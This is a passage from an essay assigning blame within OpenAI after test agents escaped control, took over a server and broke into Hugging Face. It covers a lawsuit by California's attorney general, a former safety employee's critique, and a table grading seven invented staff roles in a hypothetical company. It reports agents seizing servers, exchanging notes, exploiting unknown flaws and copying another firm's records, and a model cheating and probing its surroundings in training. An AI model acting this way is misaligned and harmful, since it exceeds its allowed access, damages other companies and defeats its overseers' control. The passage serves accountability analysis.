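California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI. He alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a defective environment without enough supervision, which made the attack foreseeable, and that it misled the public (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Eight state attorneys general have brought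 a separate suit under consumer protection laws.

These allegations are against the company, and a court could find that OpenAI was careless without deciding whether an engineer or an executive was to blame. Hawley's letter may be more useful for grading individuals, because he asks why OpenAI continued testing after seeing signs of rogue activity. A full answer would have to explain who decided to continue and what they had been told.

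### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson blames OpenAI's culture. He worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft its framework for managing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned around the beginning of October 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He considers incidents like the Hugging Face breach typical of the industry, given how fast and flexibly people in it work (MK's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026)).

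Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of backup, so that an ordinary human mistake does not lead to disaster. On-call staff will sometimes misjudge an alert. If a company is set up so that one such mistake can expose other companies to attack, the people who set it up that way may be more to blame than the person who misjudged the alert.

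OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI's training pauses partly support this reply, but they came after the breach, and Robinson complains that the company waits for problems to emerge before fixing them.

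His account is limited evidence. He oversaw reports on models that OpenAI launched, but an internal prototype did most of the attacking, so he may have known little first-hand about the decisions of June and July. Blaming a culture can also mean blaming nobody, which is Thompson's objection to collective responsibility. Particular people create a culture of haste, for example by setting launch dates or promoting the managers who meet them.

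Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports Robinson as saying that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible. If someone with his position and experience found it so hard, an intern could hardly have managed it.

### Negligent, or reasonable under uncertainty?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server, and the company says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Bonta and Hawley think the danger was visible at the time.

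The engineers who maintained the server have a good excuse, since they could not have repaired flaws they didn't know about. The unknown flaws are a weaker excuse for resuming the tests on 7 July. By then staff knew that agents had taken over the server once, and a careful person would have expected the agents to look for another way in. Thompson's standard for executives, that they need only have been able to foresee the kind of failure, seems right here too.

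Hindsight is still a danger, but here a critic can name specific steps, as the appeal judges in Bemba's case asked. Staff could have stopped the run on 27 June, or kept the tests off in July until somebody had read the agents' messages to one another. Better monitoring was also feasible. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, and it says the system it has since extended to research would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

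However, these tests exist to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. A company that stopped them at every odd alert would learn less about its models, which could also be dangerous. The on-call staff may have had good reasons for letting the run continue in June, but OpenAI has not published any. The need to learn about models is a weaker justification for the restart, because a delay of a few days would have done little harm compared with the risk of another escape. On the facts that OpenAI reports, somebody was probably negligent about the restart, but not necessarily the person who ordered it, who may have received a reassuring and incomplete account of what had happened.

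People also disagree more broadly about whether staff at AI companies are negligent in doing this work at all. Robinson agrees with other recently departed staff that the companies are not being "nearly careful enough". Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems more capable than humans will kill everyone. Critics call such warnings unscientific because nobody can test them (MK).

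An employee who shares Irving's estimate and keeps making models more capable would face a charge of recklessness rather than negligence, because she has noticed the risk. She would have to argue that the risk is justified, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A colleague who thinks the danger is tiny is not reckless, but he is negligent if he formed that opinion without looking at the evidence. If he has looked carefully and still disagrees with Irving, he is acting reasonably, even if he turns out to be wrong.

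That defence doesn't cover careless work. An employee can reasonably doubt that AI will ever threaten humanity and still be negligent in running a test that might break into another company's computers. Showing that everyone in the industry works the same way doesn't help much either, because the law's reasonable person is not the average employee of a hurried company. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power is imperfect, since engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands these models. But if staff can't predict what an agent will do, they have more reason to add precautions.

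### Seven roles in a hypothetical company

Suppose another AI company tests whether its agents can break into computers. The agents take over a server inside the company. Staff repair it and restart the tests two days later, and within a week the agents break into another firm's systems and copy its customers' records. The seven people in the table and what each of them knew are invented, and none of them represents anyone at OpenAI. Each grade concerns only that person's own conduct.

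| Role | Likely knowledge | Influence | Cost of refusing or speaking up | Duty to act | Grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Saw the agents' notes in the logs and realised they should not be there; did not know the agents could get out | Could have told the on-call engineer | Some embarrassment, perhaps a weaker reference | Report anything alarming | **Low.** She stayed silent about a fault she knew of, but could not judge how serious it was |
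| Infrastructure engineer | Knew that every test used the same login for the server | Could have fixed this if given the time | A bad review | Build carefully and report weaknesses | **None.** He reported it in writing and asked for time to fix it, which the evaluation lead refused |
| Capabilities researcher | Saw the model cheat and probe its surroundings during training | No say over the tests, but the people running them would have listened | Very little; she has savings and other offers | Tell the testers what she knows about the model | **Medium.** She could best predict what the agents might do, and warned nobody |
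| Evaluation lead | Knew that the agents had taken over the server and were exchanging notes | Decided to restart the tests | A missed deadline, perhaps a lost promotion | Stop unsafe tests and report honestly | **High.** He took a risk he understood, then told the chief executive that there had been "an outage" |
| Head of safety | Read that agents had taken over the server, but did not ask how | Could have blocked the restart | A quarrel with colleagues; could easily find another job | Check that the tests are safe to run | **Medium to high.** She had the power to stop the tests and a clear reason to ask questions |
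| Chief executive | Believed that the company had fixed an ordinary outage | Can stop any test; sets deadlines and budgets | Lost time and unhappy investors | Make sure that bad news reaches her | **Low** if she had no reason to doubt the account; **medium** if she had made bad news unwelcome |
| Board member | Saw a quarterly summary that did not mention the tests | With other members, can order an audit or replace the chief executive | Almost nothing | Ask who checks the most dangerous work | **Low.** He had little to go on, but had never asked |

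The evaluation lead, who is in the middle of the hierarchy, gets the highest grade because he knew the most about the danger and had the power to keep the tests off. The engineer contributed more to the break-in than the intern did, because the agents used the shared login he had set up, but he is less to blame than she is because he told someone who could act. His grade would rise if he had learned about the takeover and said nothing about the login when the tests restarted.

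### The junior who knew and stayed silent

The intern bears some blame for not telling anybody about the notes if we judge her by what she believed at the time, even though her warning might have been ignored. She could object that telling somebody would have made no difference, since the evaluation lead already knew, but she did not know that he knew. As far as she could tell, she might have been the only person who had noticed, and she could have found out in five minutes.

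How much blame the intern deserves depends largely on how the company treats interns. If it had told her on her first day whom to contact about strange behaviour by an agent, and had thanked the last person who did so, her silence would be hard to excuse. If her supervisor had snapped at her for asking questions, he would share the blame for her silence. If she had told him about the notes and he had told her to forget them, she would have done about as much as anyone could expect of an intern who did not know how dangerous the notes were.

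The capabilities researcher kept silent too. Her grade of blame is higher because she understood the model better, had less to lose and could count on being heard. A rule that anyone who knows of a fault must report it would apply to both women, but the researcher is more to blame for breaking it.

### The executive who was misinformed

The chief executive has a good excuse for the restart, because a trusted manager lied to her about it. She has to rely on what her managers tell her, since she doesn't have time to investigate every outage. A vague report would have excused her less. If the evaluation lead had told her that "some agent activity" had caused the outage, she should have asked what the agents had done.

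The chief executive may also have made the lie more likely. If she had publicly humiliated the last manager who delayed a launch, or paid the evaluation lead a bonus for finishing on time, she would be partly to blame for the outcome even though she knew nothing about the restart. Her fault would be in how she ran the company over the previous year, so a critic who examined only the week of the restart would miss it.

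Seniority affects what people can find out as well as what they can decide. The chief executive could have asked for the incident log at any time, while the intern had no right to see her emails or the board minutes. Senior people also decide who may read test results and which incidents to report further up. Junior staff are therefore usually ignorant because somebody else restricts what they can see, while executives are more often responsible for their own ignorance. The board member gets most of his information about the company from the chief executive he is supposed to supervise, so he has reason to arrange to hear from someone else, such as the head of safety or an outside auditor.

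Better rules can make it easier to act well. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A junior engineer then doesn't need much courage to stop a test, because the company has told her to. If she lets the test run anyway, she has a weaker excuse than an engineer who had no instructions. OpenAI also plans to specify who can decide to pause work and who must approve restarting it. Once a company has done that, a manager can no longer defend a restart by saying nobody knew whose decision it was.
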